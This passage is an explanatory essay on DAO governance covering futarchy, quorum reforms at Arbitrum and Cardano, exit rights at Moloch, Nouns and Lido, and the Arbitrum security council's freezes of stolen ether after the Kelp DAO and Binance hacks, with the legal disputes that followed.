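Traders can also push a harmful proposal through. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a proposer who asks a DAO to pay $1 million to their own company for useless work. The token trades at $1.00 in the fail market and would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed. With a margin of 2%, the proposer has to keep the pass price at $1.02 by buying from everyone who sells below that, at a loss of $0.04 per token. If traders sell 10 million tokens, this costs $400,000 and the proposer still gains $600,000. The scheme becomes unprofitable only if traders sell more than 25 million tokens. If the proposal fails, the program cancels the trades and the proposer loses almost nothing.

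Market prices can be misleading even when nobody cheats. Suppose an advertising campaign costs $600,000 and has a 20% chance of securing a partner. It would be worth $1.2 million with the partner and $100,000 without, so on average it loses $280,000. But if the news about the partner arrives during trading, the proposal will pass mostly in cases where the news is good. Traders may therefore bid up the pass price before the news arrives, since it reflects mainly those cases. They are correctly predicting the token's value if the proposal passes, but the DAO wants to know how passing it would change that value.

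One remedy is to decide some proposals at random and settle bets only on those. Another is to have reviewers reject vague or abusive proposals before trading starts, but the reviewers could then block good proposals and admit their own. According to a reply to the article, the danger is probably smaller in practice, because traders who saw a DAO approve one theft would expect more and sell at much lower prices, making the scheme more expensive. This is plausible for an obvious theft but less convincing for a consulting contract that might be honest.

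### Who picks the measure?

Even a perfect market would only find the best way to reach the chosen goal. If the goal is to increase total value locked, it can rise because people deposit more or because the assets already deposited go up in price. That figure also leaves out anything members value that doesn't attract deposits, such as privacy or ease of use. Using the token's price as the measure puts holders' wealth first, much as token voting does.

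Optimism based its measure on that season's goal, which the Foundation had proposed. In Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026), the Foundation said it would stop proposing season goals, partly because its strategy was changing too fast to commit to a goal for 6 to 12 months. A delegate replied that the Foundation's goals had often shifted or been poorly developed. Futarchy needs a goal that stays fixed at least until the bets are settled, so a group that can't agree on one has to go back to voting.

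### What each rule assumes about values

| Rule | What it counts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | Intensity | A credit means about the same to everyone |
| Conviction voting | Persistence | Lasting support matters more than sudden support |
| Second chamber | Members | Each member deserves an equal say |
| Futarchy | Predicted results | Members agree on one measure of success |

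Arrow would have rejected the assumption behind quadratic voting, because he thought it made "no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Quadratic voting is meant to avoid this problem by comparing what people will give up. But $100 of tokens is a larger sacrifice for a poor member than for a rich one. Giving every member equal credits removes that disparity, but a member who cares about one issue can then outvote someone who cares just as much about it and about nine others.

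Conviction voting is reasonable for small grants that can wait, and futarchy is reasonable for choices with a goal that everyone shares and can measure. A group using either rule must still decide whether its richest members, its most committed members or all its members equally should choose the goal. In a DAO that starts with token voting, the large holders usually make that decision, because replacing the old rule requires their votes.

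## How are encoded rules amended, and what protects those who disagree?

A DAO can change the rules in its code, including its voting rule, only if the code allows it. Programmers decide this when they write each contract. Some contracts include no way to change them, some let certain people adjust particular numbers, and some let people replace the whole program.

### Fixed, adjustable and replaceable code

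Nobody can amend a fixed contract, which protects its users from a majority that would worsen the terms but also prevents the group from repairing bugs. To adopt different rules, the group has to write a new contract and move to it, as DAOs using Compound's original voting contract had to do to change their quorum.

A contract with adjustable parameters lets specified accounts change a fee, a delay or a quorum without changing the contract's logic. In 2026, Arbitrum's DAO gave one such power to Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software. Offchain Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) proposed letting the company set the network's minimum fee anywhere between 0.01 and 0.10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation for two years. The minimum was then 0.02 gwei, so the company could halve it or multiply it by five. Offchain Labs argued that it needed to try out different fees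 and that a vote of more than 30 days for each change was too slow.

The proposal passed in July. According to Arbitrum's *ArbOS 61 Elara*, the DAO can vote to take the power back, but the company can change the fee without delay. Users could therefore pay five times as much for weeks before the DAO could respond, though the upper limit enforced by the contract prevents a fiftyfold increase.

Users of an upgradeable contract always call the same address, which holds their money and records. That address stores a pointer to a second program, which contains the rules, and runs its code on every call. An upgrade changes the pointer, so different rules apply to the same balances. The attacker at Tornado Cash had to trick voters in order to swap the code behind an address. In an upgradeable contract, the swap is an ordinary function, and the people who control it can install any rules, including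 one that sends them all the money.

Arbitrum uses upgradeable contracts for its core software. The DAO's voters can replace the code, and so can a 12-member security council if nine members agree. Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Upgrade Executor* (2025), a security review, describes the contracts that carry out either group's upgrades.

### Why the rule for changing rules matters most

Suppose a DAO requires a two-thirds majority for any grant above $1 million, but a simple majority can upgrade the contract. If 55% of the votes favour a $2 million grant, those voters can first install a version without the two-thirds requirement and then approve the grant. They have to hold one extra vote, but the requirement doesn't protect the minority unless removing it also takes a two-thirds majority.

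A fixed limit inside a replaceable contract constrains only those who cannot replace the contract. Offchain Labs is bound by Arbitrum's cap of 0.10 gwei because it cannot rewrite the contract alone, but the DAO or nine members of the council can.

### Arbitrum's written constitution

ArbitrumDAO has a constitution in ordinary English that describes who may change what. Smart contracts enforce some of its rules, and the rest depend on people following them, although all are equally binding under the text. The DAO stores a digital fingerprint of the text on the blockchain, which anyone can use to check that a copy is genuine, but no contract can check a proposal against the text and block it if it violates the rules.

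Proposals are either constitutional or non-constitutional. A constitutional proposal changes the constitution, installs software, authorizes a new chain or uses the power to replace core code. Most others, including requests for money, are non-constitutional. The constitution includes a non-binding guideline that members should vote against a proposal with the wrong label.

A constitutional proposal takes at least 42 days from its first informal poll to its execution, compared with 27 for an ordinary one. It also needs a larger quorum but not a larger majority, since both kinds pass if votes for outnumber votes against. Other DAOs do require a larger majority. The Ethereum Name Service, for example, requires two-thirds of votes to amend its constitution, according to *Comparing Quorum Requirements across DAOs*.

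### A quorum that members had to reach in order to lower it

Until 2025, a constitutional proposal at Arbitrum needed at least 5% of all votable tokens to be cast in favor or as abstentions. The quorum rose each month as more locked tokens became available, but delegation stayed roughly flat. ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2025) reported that participation had fallen from 8% of votable tokens in early 2024 to between 4% and 5% a year later. The DAO was close to losing the ability to amend its rules.

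A proposal to cut the quorum for constitutional proposals from 5% to 4.5% was itself constitutional, so it had to meet the 5% quorum. In 2026, a second proposal, to base the quorum on delegated tokens, had to meet the new 4.5% quorum.

| Vote | Quorum required | For and abstaining | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: cut from 5% to 4.5% | 214.6 million ARB | 234.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 2026: change to delegated tokens | 218.9 million ARB | 247.9 million | 0.4 million |

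Both passed, but the first nearly missed its quorum. About 97% of the votes for and against were in favour, but the proposal reached its quorum only in the last two days of voting, so the contract extended the voting period. If holders of another 21 million tokens had not voted, the proposal would have failed, and the next attempt would probably have faced a higher quorum.

The cut also had only a brief effect. It lowered the quorum by about 21 million ARB, but by the 2026 vote, growth in votable tokens had raised the quorum above its level before the cut. *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* estimated that the constitutional quorum was rising by 54 million ARB a year. At that rate, the turnout that approved the second reform would have fallen short of the quorum about six months later.

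krst, Sinkas and Manugotsuka, who work on governance at the research group L2BEAT, did not want to escape the trap by making takeovers easier. They consider a quorum that is hard to meet "a feature and not a bug", but they accepted that proposals with broad support should not fail merely because the quorum had become so hard to reach.

### How the new quorum works

ArbitrumDAO's *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum & Proposal Cancellation* (2026) sets the quorum as a share of delegated tokens, between a floor and a ceiling. If *D* is the number of delegated tokens and *a* is the share, then:

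quorum = min(ceiling, max(*a* × *D*, floor))

For constitutional proposals, *a* is 0.5, the floor is 150 million ARB and the ceiling is 450 million ARB. For ordinary proposals, *a* is 0.4, the floor is 100 million ARB and the ceiling is 300 million ARB.

| Delegated tokens | Constitutional quorum | Ordinary quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 150 million (floor) | 100 million (floor) |
| 348.6 million, the level in February 2026 | 174.3 million | 139.4 million |
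| 1 billion | 450 million (ceiling) | 300 million (ceiling) |

Critics in the forum thread *[Constitutional] DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* objected that the 13 largest delegates could now meet the constitutional quorum by themselves. One delegate predicted that smaller voters would stop bothering. Another wanted a two-thirds share for constitutional proposals, which would have raised the requirement to about 232 million. The 2026 vote would have narrowly met that requirement too.

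The formula also changes who can block a proposal by not voting. Under the old rule, delegates with about 130 million of the 348.6 million delegated tokens could keep a constitutional vote from reaching its quorum. Under the new formula, they would need more than 174 million. But a holder whose tokens are not yet delegated could now raise the quorum by delegating them and never voting. If 100 million tokens were delegated this way, the constitutional quorum would rise by 50 million, to 224 million. Recent constitutional votes drew between 213 million and 263 million tokens, so this could have defeated some of them. *DVP-Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* calls it an "apathetic delegator attack". The ceiling limits how far anyone can raise the quorum, but it still allows large increases.

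The DAO could still lose the ability to pass any constitutional proposal, including one to lower the quorum floor, if holders withdrew delegations until fewer than 150 million tokens remained delegated. The proposal's supporters replied that the DAO would then have to persuade more people to delegate. They regard the floor as a guarantee that enough members support any change. The security council could technically rewrite the contract, but the constitution allows it to act only in emergencies and on routine upgrades, maintenance and parameter adjustments. It is debatable whether lowering a quorum counts as an adjustment.

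Even after the reform, removing a security council member before their term ends still requires a turnout of 10% of all votable tokens, or about 485 million ARB. Holders have delegated far fewer tokens than that, so voters currently cannot remove a member this way, although they replace half the council in an election each year. Yet an ordinary constitutional proposal can abolish the entire council with a turnout of 174 million ARB.

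### A flaw in the amendment process itself

In May 2026 the Arbitrum Foundation learned of a bug that could have taken away the DAO's power to amend its core software. Arbitrum runs on top of Ethereum and keeps part of its code there. When a constitutional proposal passes, a message travels through a program called the bridge to a timelock contract on Ethereum, which executes the change. The timelock accepts proposals only from an account with the "proposer" role, which the bridge holds.

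*Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) traces the problem to a function the timelock inherited from a standard library. The function lets an account give up its own role. It checked that the call came from the bridge, but not who had sent the message through the bridge. Anyone could therefore send a message that made the bridge give up its proposer role. The timelock would then have rejected every later constitutional proposal, including any to fix the problem.

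No user's money was at risk, and an attack would not have been instant, because messages to Ethereum wait about seven days so that people can challenge false ones. The council could have intervened during that time or restored the role afterwards. The voters could have done neither, because their procedure takes weeks and depended on the part that would have broken.

The council learned of the flaw early on 22 May and installed a repair 66 hours later. It added a check to the bridge that blocks the one harmful call, and left a proper fix to the timelock for a later upgrade. The repair was small enough that the council skipped an outside audit. This was a good use of emergency powers, but it also meant that the DAO's ability to amend its rules depended on nine people who could bypass those rules.

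### Cardano's three-way division of power

The Cardano blockchain divides decisions among more people. Since January 2025, holders of its currency, ada, have been able to vote through delegates called representatives. The operators who produce Cardano's blocks vote on some matters. A constitutional committee of seven elected members checks whether proposals comply with a written constitution, and its 67% threshold means five members must agree.

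This gives Cardano a step that Arbitrum's contracts lack, in which people must compare a proposal with the written rules before the code carries it out. DRepTalk's *Cardano Governance Review* reports that in 2026 the wallet company Eternl rewrote a funding request to address the committee's objections. In another case the committee split five to two over a new budget process. The two opponents argued that an official process on the blockchain would in practice become the only route to funding. One more vote against would have blocked a plan that 68.4% of the representatives' voting power supported.

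Cardano's members can also amend the constitution by vote. A new version took effect on 24 January 2026 with 79% support from the representatives' stake, according to Cardano's website. It tightened the rules for proposal documents stored outside the blockchain and abolished a separate, preliminary vote on budgets.

The 79% excludes holders who had chosen to abstain automatically. They held 8.4 billion of the 14.2 billion ada in a snapshot that CardanoCube published during the vote. If that share stayed the same, the supporters held about a third of the total. Representatives who did not vote counted as opposed, however, so a small group could not have passed the amendment just because nobody else noticed it, as happened at Build Finance.

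High thresholds make people revise their plans. Withdrawals from Cardano's treasury need 67% of the representatives' voting power. The software company Tweag failed with a two-year request, then won 70.1% for a one-year version that asked for less than half as much money. HLabs, another developer, requested 8 million ada and fell 0.23 percentage points short. It then split the request into two of 4.6 million each, which raised the total by 1.2 million.

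Cardano's spending limit was less firm. In August 2026, a request for 120 million ada for a project called Cardano PRIME would have pushed spending past the period's limit of 350 million. The representatives raised the limit to 500 million and approved the payment about ten days later. Changing the limit takes only a majority, while a withdrawal takes 67%, so a request with enough support to pass will usually have enough to raise the limit too.

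The choice of procedure can also decide who has a veto. In September 2026, a package that would have cut the minimum fee charged by Cardano's block producers failed, with support from only 34.5% of the producers' stake. Its sponsor then filed the fee cut separately, in a category where the producers have no vote.

### Time to leave before a change

Every procedure described so far lets some people impose a rule on others. A DAO can soften this by letting those who object leave before the rule applies to them.

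Arbitrum delays changes so that users who disagree have time to leave. After a constitutional vote, a change waits eight days on Arbitrum, then about a week for the challenge period, then three more days on Ethereum. The first wait used to be three days. According to a proposal on Goverland, users needed seven full days to leave, plus one because the network can take up to a day to process a transaction that its operator ignores.

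These delays protect the money users keep on the network, but they do not give ARB holders a share of the DAO's treasury. The security council can bypass the delays by declaring an emergency, which lets it change the code immediately.

### Taking a share of the treasury

Moloch, a DAO that began in 2019 to pay for work on Ethereum, lets members leave with their share of the common fund. An earlier organization, called The DAO, had a split function that was meant to give its members a similar right.

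A seven-day grace period follows each vote in Moloch. During that time, members who did not vote for the proposal can "rage quit" by exchanging shares for a proportional part of the treasury. Members who voted for it have to stay until the contract has processed it, so they can't approve an expense and then quit to avoid paying for it.

Suppose the treasury holds $1 million, there are 100 shares, and the owners of 60 shares vote to pay the whole treasury to a company they control. The owners of the other 40 can leave with $400,000 before the payment, so the majority gets only the $600,000 it already owned. Exit therefore makes it unprofitable for a majority to vote itself everyone's money, as long as the minority notices within the week.

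It works less well for honest disagreements, because those who stay have to pay more. If the 60 shares had voted for a $300,000 research grant, the cost would depend on how many opponents left:

| Shares that leave | Treasury before the grant | Cost of the grant per remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $3,000 |
| 20 | $800,000 | $3,750 |
| 40 | $600,000 | $5,000 |

Moloch's original contract limited this risk with a "dilution bound". If so many members left that fewer than a third of the shares remained, the proposal failed even if it had won the vote. This kept supporters from having to pay more than three times what they expected.

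### The Nouns split

Nouns, a DAO that auctions one piece of digital art each day, adopted a group version of this right in 2023. Each artwork, called a Noun, carries one vote, and the auction proceeds go to the treasury. Owners could leave with their share of the treasury only if the holders of 20% of the Nouns agreed to form a new DAO together. Other owners then had a week to join them.

In September 2023 the owners of about 56% of the Nouns split off into a new DAO, taking about $27 million with them. The new DAO let each of them withdraw their share of the ether, and many did. This protected people who thought Nouns DAO was wasting money, but not everyone who left objected to its spending. Nouns had been selling for less than their share of the treasury, which attracted traders. If a Noun costs 28 ether and its share of the treasury is 35, a buyer who joins a split and withdraws makes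 7 ether, whatever they think of the DAO.

One could defend these traders, because their purchases raise the price for anyone who wants to sell, and the threat of a split discourages waste. If buyers value a Noun at less than its share of the cash, they evidently doubt that the DAO will spend it well. But a DAO that lets everyone withdraw at any time will struggle to save for projects that take years to pay off, or that benefit the public and never raise the token's price. The owners who stayed at Nouns kept their share of the treasury, but they had less than half as much to spend together.

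### Lido's brake on its own token holders

Lido lets people earn rewards by "staking" ether, which means locking it up to help secure Ethereum. Users receive a token called stETH for the ether they deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, control Lido's code by voting, so they can change the terms on which other people's money is held. Users who dislike a decision can withdraw, but Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that everyone who stops staking on Ethereum goes through a single queue. A large withdrawal can take weeks or months, so a harmful change could take effect before users get their ether back.

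In mid-2025, LDO holders approved a system that lets users delay proposals. Proposals normally wait 3 days. Users who object can deposit stETH in an escrow contract that nobody can alter. Once the contract holds 1% of all stETH, the wait grows to 5 days, and further deposits lengthen it to a maximum of 45. At 10%, Lido enters a "rage quit" and cannot carry out any proposals until the depositors have withdrawn all their ether.

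Lido DAO's *LIP-28*, the proposal that set out the system, makes the delay grow in proportion to the deposits between these two points. If users held 9 million stETH, deposits of 90,000 (1%) would start the longer delay, 495,000 (5.5%) would delay a proposal for about 25 days, and 900,000 (10%) would block all proposals.

Users still cannot make proposals or vote for them. They can only delay them, which gives both sides time to negotiate. LDO holders have a reason to compromise, because Lido's fees come from staking rewards and shrink when users leave. A rage quit withdraws users' own ether and ends their rewards from Lido, which discourages them from blocking proposals lightly. Those who had already requested a withdrawal and put the receipt in escrow face a further lock of 60 to 180 days.

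This protection also has drawbacks for the people who remain. A rage quit stops every proposal, not only the disputed one, so a tenth of the users can delay an improvement that the other nine-tenths want. Departures also change the DAO's later decisions. At Moloch, if the owners of 40 shares leave over a grant, the owners of the other 60 can pass the next grant without their opposition, and anyone who shared the leavers' doubts but stayed has lost most of their allies.

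## When do people override the code, and who decides?

Delays like those at Lido and Arbitrum can do harm in an emergency, so nine members of Arbitrum's security council can replace its core contracts immediately. At first the council used this power to repair software. In September 2024 it closed two holes that could have let someone stop ordinary users from making transactions, according to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*. A later notice, *Security Council Emergency Action*, describes a repair in October 2025 that took about two hours. In 2026 the council twice used the same power to take money out of somebody's account.

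### How nine people moved a hacker's ether

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents a claim on staked ether. Holders can move it between blockchains over a bridge, which should release tokens on one chain only after destroying the same number on the other. On 18 April 2026 an attacker made the bridge release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, although nobody had destroyed any. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported that only one verifier had checked the bridge's messages. LayerZero, which makes the bridge software, blamed Kelp for that setting, and Kelp replied that it was LayerZero's default.

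The attacker deposited most of the tokens with the lending program Aave and borrowed more than 82,000 ether against them. Because the tokens no longer had enough ether behind them, Aave faced a large loss. Some of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, ended up in an account on Arbitrum.

Normally nobody can spend from an account without its private key, the secret number that authorizes transactions. But the council could change the contracts that determine what counts as authorized. One of them, the inbox, sits on Ethereum and passes messages to Arbitrum, each marked with the account that sent it. The council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action*, describes three steps:

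1. The members replaced the inbox with a version that let them name any account as the sender.
2. They sent a message in the name of the attacker's account, ordering it to transfer the ether to a new address.
3. They put the original inbox back.

All three steps ran inside one Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the altered inbox between steps. The ether was gone even though the attacker still had the key.

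The freeze came about two days after the theft. The notice gives the time as 11:26pm Eastern on 21 April, but that must be a day late, because The Block published the story at 12:26am on 21 April. BroadChain's *Arbitrum Security Council Takes Emergency Action on KelpDAO Vulnerability* (2026) gives 11:26pm on 20 April. A forum commenter praised the council for acting "within hours", which understates the delay, although the council may have had only hours to act once it knew which account to target.

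Arbitrum said the council had acted with input from law enforcement about the attacker's identity. LayerZero's early findings pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. That attribution soon complicated efforts to return the money.

### Seven weeks to give it back

The council left voters to decide what to do with the ether. On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP*, asked the DAO to send it to a wallet that four organizations would jointly control and use to restore the backing of rsETH, which was short by about 76,000 tokens. The frozen ether would cover more than a third of the shortfall.

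Moving the ether again meant altering the inbox again, so the proposal had to go through the full procedure for constitutional changes:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion | 7 |
| Off-chain vote | 7 |
| Wait before the on-chain vote | 3 |
| On-chain vote | 14 to 16 |
| Wait on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Message to Ethereum | At least 7 |
| Final wait on Ethereum | 3 |
| Total | At least 49 |

This upgrade threatened only the thief, but the contracts apply the same delays to every change. Several delegates complained that Aave's borrowers would keep paying interest during the delays.

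Delegates also disagreed about who should get the ether. Some wanted users on Arbitrum repaid in full before anyone else, because Arbitrum's council had made the recovery possible. In the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, another delegate pointed out that the exploit the council acted on was unrelated to any flaw in Arbitrum, and saw no obvious reason to put Arbitrum's users first.

Aave Labs promised to cover all legal costs, with no upper limit, if someone sued the Arbitrum Foundation, Offchain Labs or the council's members. Voters would benefit only indirectly, if an insurance scheme run for the Foundation paid their claims. One delegate objected that people "should not have to weigh personal legal exposure" against taking part in a vote, but within a week they had to do so.

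### The creditors of North Korea

On 1 May the lawyer Charles Gerstein posted a restraining notice in the DAO's forum, with permission from a federal court in New York. His clients held three unpaid American judgments against North Korea, totaling about $877 million before interest. DL News reports that they included Han Kim and Yong Kim, relatives of a pastor whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed. Gerstein argued that if Lazarus had stolen the ether, it was North Korean property and his clients could claim it, according to The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit*. The notice forbade the DAO to transfer the ether and threatened punishment for contempt of court.

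A court order needs someone to obey it. The news site ForkLog (2026) reported that the court papers classed Arbitrum's DAO as a general partnership, which is how American law often treats people who run a business together without forming a company. Each partner can be personally liable for all the partnership's debts, whereas a shareholder normally risks only what they paid for their shares. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* warned that members who defied the order might face unlimited personal liability, and doubted that Aave's promise would protect them.

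It is far from clear whether the partners would be everyone who owns ARB, everyone who has delegated it, or only the people who voted to move the ether. If every owner counted, the partners would include someone who bought $20 of tokens on an exchange and never heard of Kelp DAO.

The off-chain vote was already under way, and it continued. It closed on 7 May with 182.2 million votes (90.96%) in favour and most of the rest abstaining, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). ForkLog had put support above 99% in the first days. The notice probably explains part of the drop, since at least one delegate who abstained cited legal risk. The vote was not binding, despite the headline, and another 35 days of procedure remained.

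Aave LLC, the American arm of Aave Labs, asked the court on 4 May to cancel the notice. The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026) reports the company's argument that nobody had proved North Korea was behind the theft, and that a thief does not own stolen goods anyway. A delegate made a similar point in the forum, using "code is law" against the creditors by arguing that the exploit had violated what the software was meant to do. In 2016, people who appealed to intention in this way had to persuade those who ran Ethereum, but this time they had to persuade a judge, who could apply ordinary property law without deciding what the bridge was meant to do.

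On 8 May the judge modified the notice to let the DAO vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC. She ordered that voting or helping with the transfer would not violate the notice. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not use it until the court agreed. The Defiant described the ruling as procedural because it did not decide who owned the ether.

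Aave Labs and colleagues rewrote the proposal to match, and the Arbitrum Foundation advised the DAO to continue. One delegate had found that the wallet in the first version actually needed two of three signatures, not three of four, from addresses that nobody could connect with the named organizations. Another noticed that the new version's code would move 0.05 ether less than the amount stated in its text. The difference, about $100, was the network fee, which could only be paid from the frozen account.

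L2BEAT's krst and Manugotsuka voted for the transfer. In the thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, they denied that the transfer set a precedent for courts compelling a DAO to act, since the judge had not ordered the DAO to do anything. This is true, but the voters could now only send the ether to the recipient the court had accepted, leave it frozen, or risk contempt of court by following their original plan.

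On 13 May, the judge postponed the next hearing in the dispute and asked for further arguments, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026). The New York statute quoted in the notice ends this kind of restraint on a third party after one year, so the restraint could expire without a ruling.

The delay mattered less to the victims than it might have. A relief fund called DeFi United had raised more than $300 million by the end of April, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. Its organizers planned to borrow replacement money while the court decided.

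### The second freeze

After the April freeze, a commenter asked what would stop the council from using this power again "under less clear circumstances", and the council used it again six months later.

On 29 October, hackers stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. That evening, New York time, the council used the same method to take 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million ARB from an account linked to the theft. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written summary of the council's notice and a technical analysis, adds that the forced transactions also cancelled any transfers the attacker might have signed in advance. In *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) valued the seized assets at $30 million. That was about 1% of everything frozen after the hack, and companies froze most of the total.

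The two cases look alike technically, but the argument for restitution is weaker in the second. Kelp's token holders and Aave's lenders had no guarantee that anyone would repay them, whereas Binance had already promised to cover its customers' losses from its own money and an emergency fund. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) that the recovered assets would help replace what Binance had spent. The assets were still stolen, but returning them would benefit one very large company.

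On 5 November, Binance asked for the assets back. Its proposal copied much of Aave's, with an estimate of 49 days and a promise to cover, without a cap, the legal costs of the Foundation, Offchain Labs and the council. Drawing on a lesson from the spring, Binance also said it would pause the process if a court order restricted the transfer.

By 2 December the on-chain vote had 160.6 million ARB in favour and had met its quorum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The quorum rule that Arbitrum had replaced earlier in the year would have required about 219 million, leaving the vote well short. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, so Binance could not receive anything before 22 December even if the proposal passed.

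Binance also went to the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial district with its own legal system. It obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. A further order required 18 firms to keep about $2.85 billion frozen, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026).

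At a hearing on 1 December, the judge gave holders of stolen assets six weeks to hand them over. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Binance must keep whatever it receives separate until a court ruling or settlement determines who owns it. Binance's barrister said the company had reached an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation.

The New York creditors had addressed the DAO as a group of partners. In Abu Dhabi, Binance dealt with the Foundation, a legal body that can hire lawyers and sign documents. A court can deal with such a body much more easily, but the Foundation has no key to the frozen address. If the voters refused to release assets that a judge wanted returned, the judge would have to pressure the voters or the council.

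### Slower and faster responses elsewhere

Aave had no equivalent power over the attacker's ether in April. In the thread under the council's notice, Robby Greenfield of tokedex.org wrote that Aave's voting process was too slow to change its lending limits before the damage spread. Miller (2026) reported in *Aave's Strategic ETH Transfer in Response to Kelp DAO Exploit* that Aave did freeze its rsETH markets. A freeze prevents further borrowing but does not recover funds already borrowed. Miller gives estimates of between $124 million and $230 million for the resulting bad debt.

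Aave liquidated the attacker's positions on 6 May, 18 days after the theft, and dealt with the collateral as its members had voted. Aave could safely wait because its own contracts held the collateral, and the attacker could not withdraw it without repaying. But the attacker could have moved the ether on Arbitrum at any moment. A group may therefore need a fast procedure for assets that an attacker can move, but it can leave the rest to a vote.

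Companies can move faster still. Tether and Circle issue tokens worth a dollar each and keep the power to block any holder. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that they blacklisted balances within an hour of the Binance hack. They did not have to ask their users, and no later vote will decide what happens to the money.

In 2025, thieves robbed Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The validators, who process Sui's transactions, refused to handle transfers from accounts that held about $160 million of the stolen funds. They then voted, with votes weighted by stake, for an upgrade that moved the money to a recovery wallet without the thieves' signature. This resembles Ethereum's 2016 hard fork more than Arbitrum's council, because the people running the network had to cooperate. Nine people would find this procedure harder to abuse,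 but it depends on validators being few enough and well connected enough to act together within hours.

### What the council's power amounts to

The case for discretion is strong when a theft is clear. If Arbitrum's members had voted before freezing the ether, the thief would have had about seven weeks' warning. 蕃新聞 reported that the Binance hackers had already converted about 80% of the stolen SOL, another currency, into bitcoin to avoid freezes. The council also sensibly froze the money but left the voters to choose who should get it. One delegate praised this for keeping emergency power "subordinate to constitutional governance".

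Arbitrum promised that only a vote could release the ether, but no technical limit enforces that promise. The vote would release the ether by the same method the council had used to take it, with a temporary inbox and a message in another account's name. Nine council members could use that method again at any time without a vote. The contracts do not confine the council to freezing stolen money, so Greenfield's description of its power as general-purpose is more accurate than another commenter's praise for its "narrow scope".

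The October freeze shows how far this could go, because it included governance tokens. The 74.6 million ARB could carry almost half the votes needed for a constitutional quorum. Taking them from a thief is easy to defend, but the same method would work on an honest holder. Nine council members could take the ARB of people who wanted to abolish the council, or redirect those people's delegations. There is no sign that any member has considered this. It would be visible on the blockchain, and the members are publicly listed, so they would risk their reputations and probably prosecution. Even so, the voters' control over the council depends on the council not using this power against them.

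The power to override the code also attracts legal claims. While the hackers held the ether, the creditors could not sue anyone able to hand it over. The freeze put it within reach of identifiable people in countries with courts, and the creditors went after it 11 days later. ForkLog quotes the commentator PaperImperium, who thought the council had done the DAO no favour. One could reply that courts are supposed to handle stolen property, and that a judge is better placed than token holders to decide between two groups of victims. But every successful freeze makes it harder for the council to tell the next court that it cannot move someone's money, and the next order might come from a government that wants a dissident's savings.

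### What written limits would change

Several people who supported the April freeze asked for published rules. They wanted to know which conditions justify bypassing a vote, who may request an action, and what the council must disclose afterwards. How much a scope limit would change depends on where the DAO draws it:

| Possible limit | Kelp DAO freeze | Binance freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Only flaws in Arbitrum's own software | Not allowed | Not allowed |
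| Only thefts that harm people using Arbitrum | Allowed | Doubtful |
| Any clear theft, if the money is still in the thief's account | Allowed | Allowed |

The first rule would give users the most certainty about their own accounts, but it would let thieves keep money that the council could have recovered. The last covers both freezes, but someone still has to judge what counts as a clear theft. Many opponents of Compound's disputed grant saw it as a theft, for example, while its supporters saw it as an investment. A rule could exclude such cases by applying only when the person who took the money had no right to it under the software's published description, or it could require a court order unless someone is about to move the money out.

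Programmers could not easily write any of these limits into the contracts, because the council can replace the contracts, and it needs that power to fix bugs that nobody can predict. One possible solution is to give a small group only the power to pause a suspicious account for a few days, and to require more signatures or a short delay for replacing core contracts. This would have slowed the two-hour repair of October 2025, so the DAO would have to accept more risk from bugs in return for less risk from its council.

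Expiry dates are useful too, but it would make more sense to apply them to the council's authority to move people's assets than to individual freezes. If a freeze lapsed after 30 days without a vote, the thief would get the stolen ether back before a vote could finish, since Arbitrum's full procedure takes 49 days. If the council's authority lapsed each year unless voters renewed it, they would regularly have to decide whether to keep it, rather than needing a majority and a quorum to remove it. With turnout so low, however, the authority might lapse because too few people voted, and the DAO might not discover this until the next theft.

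Fuller reports would be the easiest change to make. Arbitrum's constitution already requires the council to justify its emergency actions, and in its September 2024 report the council explained what it had done and why. In its April notice, the council described in detail how it moved the ether but gave no criteria for doing so again. It could also disclose who asked for the freeze, what evidence the members saw, how many signed and which alternatives they rejected. Voters could use this information at the next council election. Some of it might have to wait, because the creditors based their claim on public statements that Lazarus was responsible, and a detailed report in April would have given them more to quote.

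## Which DAOs have worked, and why have others closed?

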